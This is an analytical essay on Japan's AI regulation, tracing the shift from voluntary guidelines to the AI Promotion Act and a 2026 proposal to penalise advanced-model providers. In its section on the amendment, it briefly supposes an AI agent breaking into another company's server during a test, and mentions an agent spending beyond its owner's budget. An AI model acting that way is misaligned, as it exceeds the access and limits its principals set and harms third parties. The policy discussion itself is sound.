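Sambe's argument about liability is stronger. He argued that if a self-driving car hits a pedestrian and nobody knows who is responsible, the public will reject the cars and the industry will disappear. He also described a Japanese company that supplied facial recognition to British police. A court then found that the police had used it unlawfully. He thought clear rules would have steered the company towards customers who could use the product legally. In both examples regulation helps business, contrary to the assumption behind Sudoh's case.

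### Whether the replies succeed

Souichirou Kozuka, a legal scholar, offers a reply based on corporate governance. He builds on a suggestion by Simon Deakin, a professor at Cambridge, that Japanese companies may suit an age of rapid innovation because they consider employees and society as well as shareholders. METI cites Kozuka as arguing that Japan should explore this direction. The ministry hoped that guidelines would build on companies' concern for employees and society and spread trust along the supply chain. The reply has some force where the affected people have a continuing relationship with the company, but rejected job applicants have no such relationship and may not even know that the employer used AI.

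Habuka replies that Japan already has binding law where it matters. He cites data protection and liability law, as well as rules requiring large online platforms to disclose the main factors behind their search rankings and high-speed traders to register and manage risk. These examples correct the impression that AI in Japan is unregulated. But they answer Shimpo only in part, because Habuka's own account of negligence and product liability shows the limits of that protection, and he names no general duty to test AI before sale.

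Habuka also notes that companies have abandoned some AI projects after public criticism even though they had not necessarily broken any rule. Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, centres her defence on such pressure, arguing that Japanese companies follow government guidelines because they fear damage to their reputation, the loss of government support or stricter regulation later. Leading companies also sit on the committees that write the guidelines, which commits them to the result. Yoshinaga and Habuka both helped draft the AI Guidelines for Business.

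Concern for reputation is the most direct answer to the objection, since it gives companies a reason to comply without a fine. METI's experts similarly warned that companies might treat even a non-binding checklist as an obligation. But reputation works only when somebody discovers the misconduct, and a hiring tool that marks down older applicants may not make the news as a leak of personal data does.

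The defence is also hard to reconcile with the argument about innovation. Yoshinaga wrote in 2024 that if Japan suddenly regulated AI comprehensively, nobody would want to develop it, because listed companies there avoid even slight risks. If such companies already follow the guidelines as faithfully as she says, a law with the same content would add little to their work. They would have reason to fear punishment for an honest mistake, but lawmakers could reduce that fear with clear duties and modest penalties. The law would most affect companies that now ignore the guidelines.

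Yoshinaga accepts that her case depends on trust. She writes that regulation would be unavoidable if companies stopped following the guidelines and harmed people. That is a reasonable condition, but somebody has to check whether this has happened, and METI had proposed only to monitor use of the guidelines loosely, for example by survey.

### What Japanese companies and citizens wanted

Ryo Ogawa, a legal scholar at Kokugakuin University, interviewed people at ten large technology firms and three medical start-ups in early 2023 for *Future Prospects from a Survey of Japanese Businesses' and Citizens' Views on AI Regulation* (Ogawa, 2024). He also held group interviews with 12 citizens and surveyed 1,000 adults aged 20 to 69 who had heard of AI. The electronics company NEC supported the research, but its staff did not attend the interviews with the other large firms.

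The companies were less hostile to law than the public debate suggested. Interviewees at seven firms supported rules proportionate to risk, and six worried that strong legislation could obstruct innovation. Three said rules could encourage innovation by giving companies a standard to meet and surpass. Four welcomed outside certification, partly because it would protect their reputations. Three said some other companies were not paying enough attention to the risks, which weakens the claim that business culture is sufficient.

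Ogawa noticed that companies and industry associations had nevertheless praised the AI Guidelines for Business for being soft law in their public comments. He suggests that the interviewees were speaking anonymously and for themselves, while a company that publicly accepts some regulation may invite more than it wants. He also notes that the guidelines cover the accuracy of AI, which companies were especially reluctant to have regulated by law. If he is right about anonymity, the ministries' consultations overstated business opposition to binding rules, though thirteen companies are too few to establish this.

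Ogawa used a hiring tool as his example in the group interviews. Nine of the 12 participants had a somewhat negative impression of it, and nine wanted some form of regulation. Several assumed the software made the decision alone, although in the description a manager made it.

In the survey, some 55% leaned towards having government or industry bodies regulate AI firmly, while 12% preferred to leave it to companies' own judgement. When Ogawa asked about specific safeguards, such as explaining errors or checking accuracy, about 40% chose government guidelines, 20 to 30% chose a law with sanctions, about 20% chose industry guidelines, and at most 10% chose companies' own policies. Sudoh's councils could fairly claim that government guidelines were the most popular option. But when respondents explained why rules were necessary, about 40% said that companies would not act properly without them.

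Ogawa concludes that Japan should use both statutes and guidelines. Statutes should ban clearly illegitimate uses and impose duties that legislators can define precisely, such as keeping logs so that investigators can find out what went wrong. Guidelines should cover accuracy, where the right standard varies by product. This division keeps the flexibility that Sudoh valued for unsettled questions, and the logs would give the rejected applicant's lawyer a record to examine. Ogawa also criticises the ministries for not explaining clearly how stakeholders had shaped the AI Guidelines for Business or would shape later versions.

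## Japan's AI law and the turn towards penalties, 2025–2026

On 21 March 2025, while Japan's first AI bill was before the Diet, Sudoh gave a talk on generative AI and education. His slides, *Advanced Generative AI Systems and the Training of AI Talent* (2025), still list him as chair of both the Social Principles council and the AI Network Society conference. In them he develops the ideas about deliberation and trust that he put forward in 2018, but he does not mention the bill or discuss whether rules should be binding.

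Sudoh proposed that universities act as an agora, the public square of an ancient Greek city, where people representing different interests would debate advanced AI. He named business, civil society, government, the legal profession, education, workers, and researchers in engineering, the life sciences and the humanities. Including workers would broaden the debate, since no trade union had a seat on the Social Principles council. A university can also host a debate without a ministry choosing the participants. Sudoh did not explain how such a debate would lead to rules.

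He also wanted better ways to measure whether AI is "responsible", which he took to mean privacy and data governance, transparency, security and safety, and fairness. In 2018 he had hoped that AI companies would earn trust by disclosing information, and measurement would let outsiders check what they disclosed. But regulators need the same tools to enforce a binding safety standard, so the need for better measurement does not favour soft law.

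As in 2016, Sudoh called for studying several scenarios, this time for artificial general intelligence. He wanted the work to be sustained, and pointed to studies at the OECD and the European AI Office.

Sudoh also discussed the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that reads the opinions of a group and drafts a statement that everyone in it might accept. In a trial of 439 people in Britain, 56% preferred its statements to a human mediator's. Sudoh wrote that AI could mediate but could not yet chair a debate, because a chair also has to persuade the participants, and he asked whether people should ever let it chair one. He also noticed that the machine's statements drifted towards a compromise between the opinions. Human councils also compromise, as his own did when it left military AI out of its principles.

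### What the AI Promotion Act requires

A government study group began preparing the Act in July 2024. Susumu Hirano, Sudoh's deputy on the AI Network Society conference, was a member, according to the Cabinet Office's *Summary of Proceedings, Fourth Meeting* (2024). The group recommended a suitable combination of law and guidelines, with companies cooperating voluntarily. The group also said in its *Interim Report* (2025) that the government should keep studying the legal framework as risks developed.

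The public submitted far more comments than in 2019, when the Social Principles drew 115. *Results of the Call for Comments* (2025) lists 4,557, with 4,217 from 1,868 individuals and the rest from 38 organisations. The organisations included technology companies and groups representing consumer advisers, newspapers, animation and the recording industry.

The Diet passed the Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. The Cabinet Office's reasons for it, given in *Status of Discussions in the AI Strategy Panel* (2025), were that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that many people were anxious about the technology. The Act created a strategy headquarters, made up of the prime minister and all other ministers, and required a basic plan for AI.

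Two articles matter most to companies. Under Article 7, businesses that use AI must cooperate with national and local government measures. Under Article 16, the state gathers information on AI and analyses cases in which someone has infringed people's rights by using AI for a wrongful purpose or in an improper way. It can then give businesses guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". Neither article carries a penalty, as the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun explained in *Review of the AI Act* (2026).

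The Act therefore works largely like soft law. Suppose software for screening job applications marks down older people. If the government considered this an improper use that infringed their rights, it could investigate and advise the seller to correct the software. The seller could refuse without penalty, and the Act would not entitle the applicants to an explanation. The Act does improve on the 2017 guidelines by giving the government the job of looking into such cases.

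The government's new AI strategy panel first met in September 2025. The attendees listed in the Cabinet Office's summary include Hiroaki Kitano, Sudoh's deputy on the Social Principles council, and Shinnosuke Fukuoka, one of that council's lawyers, but not Sudoh himself.

### Quick revision and short consultations

The Act also required the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. The government issued them in December 2025, along with the first basic plan, and the ministries published version 1.2 of the AI Guidelines for Business in March 2026.

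The government began revising the basic plan after only about six months. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* (2026), it was responding to rapid advances in AI and the growing risk of cyberattacks, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. In slides of July 2026, the Cabinet Office promised to keep responding flexibly as the technology advanced and to encourage ministries to review their own work. The revision put into practice the agile governance that Sudoh had supported in 2018.

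But the speed left little time for deliberation. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, complained in *Comments on the Draft AI Basic Plan* (2026) that the public had less than a week to respond, and said that much the same had happened with the Act's guidelines. It asked for about a month. Sudoh saw both deliberation and easy revision as advantages of soft law, but if officials revise a text every few months and allow a few days for comments, the frequent revisions limit deliberation and are likely to disadvantage small groups without policy staff the most.

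### Training data as a test of voluntary rules

Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement* describes the government's draft code on generative AI and intellectual property, which has no legal force. Under the code, businesses that operate generative AI should disclose how they collect training data, information they have strong reasons to withhold, and respond to requests under certain conditions. In 2017, by contrast, the AI Network Society conference told developers that it did not expect them to disclose training data.

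An illustrator may suspect that a company trained an image generator on her work, but only the company knows what it used. An honest answer may give her evidence for a lawsuit, and no binding rule requires the company to respond. Concern for reputation also gives it little reason to answer, because the public cannot easily tell a company with nothing to disclose from one that is hiding something. The code could still work where companies want licences from publishers or studios and need their goodwill. The EU, by contrast, requires a summary of training content.

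### Why the government turned to penalties

A Cabinet Office working group began reviewing the AI Promotion Act and related systems on 28 October 2026. On 9 November, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who had circulated the Takamatsu proposal as communications minister in 2016, told an international conference on AI security hosted by France that Japan would carry out the review.

The group had seven members: three professors, two lawyers, the head of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of the business federation Keidanren. George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired it. Sudoh was not a member. The group included no one from a trade union or a citizens' group, so it fell well short of the forum he had described the year before.

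The group gave its reasons in a draft outline on 18 November, which Nihon Jiji Shimbun summarised in *Draft Outline of the AI Act Review* (2026). Concern had grown during 2026 that AI could cause serious harm, either through its use in cyberattacks or in terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or through unexpected behaviour. The EU and California already imposed duties on AI developers. The group also reported that some businesses had not cooperated with state inquiries under Article 16.

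That last reason bears directly on the objection that nobody can enforce voluntary rules. But the group did not name the companies or the inquiries, so readers cannot tell how common or serious the refusals were. If the companies were foreign, Yoshinaga's claim that Japanese businesses follow government guidance could still be true, but their compliance would be of limited help because many people in Japan use models made abroad.

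Members found other gaps at the first meeting, though the published summary does not name the speakers. One said that voluntary information-gathering worked in some areas but not in others, and that some disclosure might now need binding law. Another pointed out that Article 16 assumes an infringement has already happened, which makes it doubtful whether the state can demand a report about a danger that has not yet caused harm. Existing industry-specific laws mostly cover the use of AI, leaving its development and testing unregulated.

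Members also warned against going too far. They feared that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the law applied to them, and that domestic firms would carry most of the burden if Japan could not enforce its rules abroad. These fears are a more precise version of Sudoh's concern about innovation, and lawmakers can address them by drafting clearly.

### What the amendment would do

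The officials serving the group sorted AI by performance and type of risk. They saw a strong need for binding law only where a high-performance system poses one of the specified risks, such as cyberattacks. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover everything else. In its draft outline, the group said that regulating the development or use of AI as such was "not appropriate", and that the basic policy of promoting AI did not need to change.

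The government's AI strategy panel presented an outline of the bill on 27 November. It would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks and report serious incidents, according to a Japanese news agency report carried by Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT Home, relaying Kyodo News in *Japan Plans to Revise Its AI Law* (2026), adds that providers would have to make their systems refuse questions about, for example, methods of cyberattack or how to make biological weapons. They would also have to prevent unintended behaviour such as breaking into another company's servers. Users of AI would not face penalties.

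The penalties would be indirect. For example, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, might break into another company's server during a test. If the law covered both the provider and the incident, the provider would have to report it, and the government could ask for more information. If officials judged the safeguards inadequate, they would first recommend improvements, then issue an order if the provider ignored the recommendation. The provider would be penalised for the poor safeguards only if it disobeyed the order, but it could also be penalised for refusing to report.

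A provider would therefore not face a penalty under this law simply because its safeguards had failed. This resembles the reasoning about unavoidable accidents in METI's 2021 report. It also partly addresses Sudoh's concern about obstructing research, since a company that makes an honest mistake gets a chance to correct it. But a careless company gets the same chance, and the harm may be done before officials issue an order.

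The draft outline of 18 November did not specify the size of the penalties. The only figures come from *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a Pakistani technology site. They need to be checked against the bill. Faisal reports fines of up to ¥100 million (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey orders and up to a year in prison for individuals. He also says officials could inspect premises and publicly name companies that do not comply. The government plans to submit the bill to the ordinary Diet session of 2027, which usually opens in January.

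If that figure is right, the maximum fine would equal the current maximum for disobeying the data protection regulator. Large AI companies could easily afford it. Inspections and being publicly named would probably matter more to them, so the new law would still rely partly on reputation.

The working group proposed covering providers whose AI is capable of playing a central part in causing serious harm and is used to a certain extent by people in Japan. Foreign providers would be covered on the same terms. The group would consider exempting specialised services that carry little risk, and it was reluctant to place the same duties on companies that only build another firm's model into their products.

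There is still no performance threshold. The EU and California use the amount of computation used to train a model, but one member of the group objected that the computation needed would fall over time and that the law should also measure what a model can do. The group wanted a larger role for Japan's AI Safety Institute, which already evaluates models. The people writing a binding rule now need the better measuring tools that Sudoh called for.

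### What the companies asked for

On 11 November the working group heard from NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI Japan. Anthropic Japan called voluntary efforts by AI companies "insufficient" and supported government oversight, with clear rules only for developers of the most advanced models. It proposed binding duties to report serious incidents and to publish a risk report every six months. It also wanted a single evaluation and a single report to be accepted by several countries.

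Google advised against a rigid approach and opposed duties that apply before a company releases a system. It wanted incident reports only for cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer of language models, asked for protection of trade secrets and warned that domestic companies would be at a disadvantage if the rules did not cover services run from abroad.

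These statements fit Ogawa's 2023 finding that companies were more willing to accept rules proportionate to risk than the public debate suggested. They do not show that binding rules are harmless to innovation. A large company that already reports to regulators in Europe and California could follow a matching Japanese rule at little extra cost, but smaller developers may not be able to. The draft outline shares several of the companies' requests, including consistency with foreign rules and care with trade secrets. Outsiders cannot fully trace the companies' influence because the Cabinet Office has withheld the documents that OpenAI Japan and Sakana AI provided.

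### Removing rules that hinder AI

While one group was drafting penalties, a panel on AI and digital reform was considering which existing rules hinder AI. The panel first met on 24 November 2026, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported in *Who Is Responsible If an AI Orders Over Budget?* (2026). It is examining how much of the work reserved for licensed professionals AI may do, and who is liable for a contract that an AI agent makes. It planned to settle its basic approach by the end of the year.

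Together, the two reviews roughly follow Sudoh's 2018 position, which combined removing obstacles with protecting users. But the question about contracts is not simply a matter of deregulation. If an agent spends more than its owner allowed, the owner, the seller or the maker of the agent has to bear the loss. A clear rule could encourage businesses to use agents. Sambe made a similar argument about liability for self-driving cars.

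### Whether Japan and the EU are converging

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information from providers, evaluate their models, restrict access to the EU market and impose fines. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed simplifying the AI Act and delaying the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring until December 2027 at the latest, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products until August 2028 at the latest.

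The table compares Japan's proposal with the laws that its working group studied.

| | Japan's proposed amendment | EU rules for general-purpose models | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | High performance and a certain level of use in Japan, with no figure yet | Systemic risk presumed from 10²⁵ training operations | 10²⁶ training operations |
| What can bring a penalty | Refusing to report or disobeying an order | Breaking the rules | Breaking the rules |
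| Maximum penalty for a company | ¥100 million, according to Faisal | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million |

For the most advanced models, the Japanese and EU systems would both require safeguards and incident reports, cover foreign companies and give officials the power to punish. Japan's working group said it wanted its rules to be consistent with those abroad. The penalties would still differ greatly, however. For a provider with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the EU's maximum is €300 million, hundreds of times the reported Japanese figure.

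The EU and Japan still regulate most other AI very differently. The EU has proposed delaying its duties on hiring software but still intends to make them binding. Japan's working group, like METI in 2021, rejected a single law for all AI risks, so hiring software there would stay under guidelines and existing law, and the amendment would not help an applicant whom the software wrongly rejected.

The Japanese review also weakens the argument that legislation is too slow for AI. The working group went from its first meeting to a draft outline in three weeks, and the government plans to submit an amendment bill to the Diet less than two years after the original Act. Waiting allowed officials in 2026 to aim at specific dangers that were much harder to identify in 2016. But it also left the state unable to compel answers when some companies declined to cooperate, and the state will lack that power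 until the Diet passes the amendment and it takes effect.
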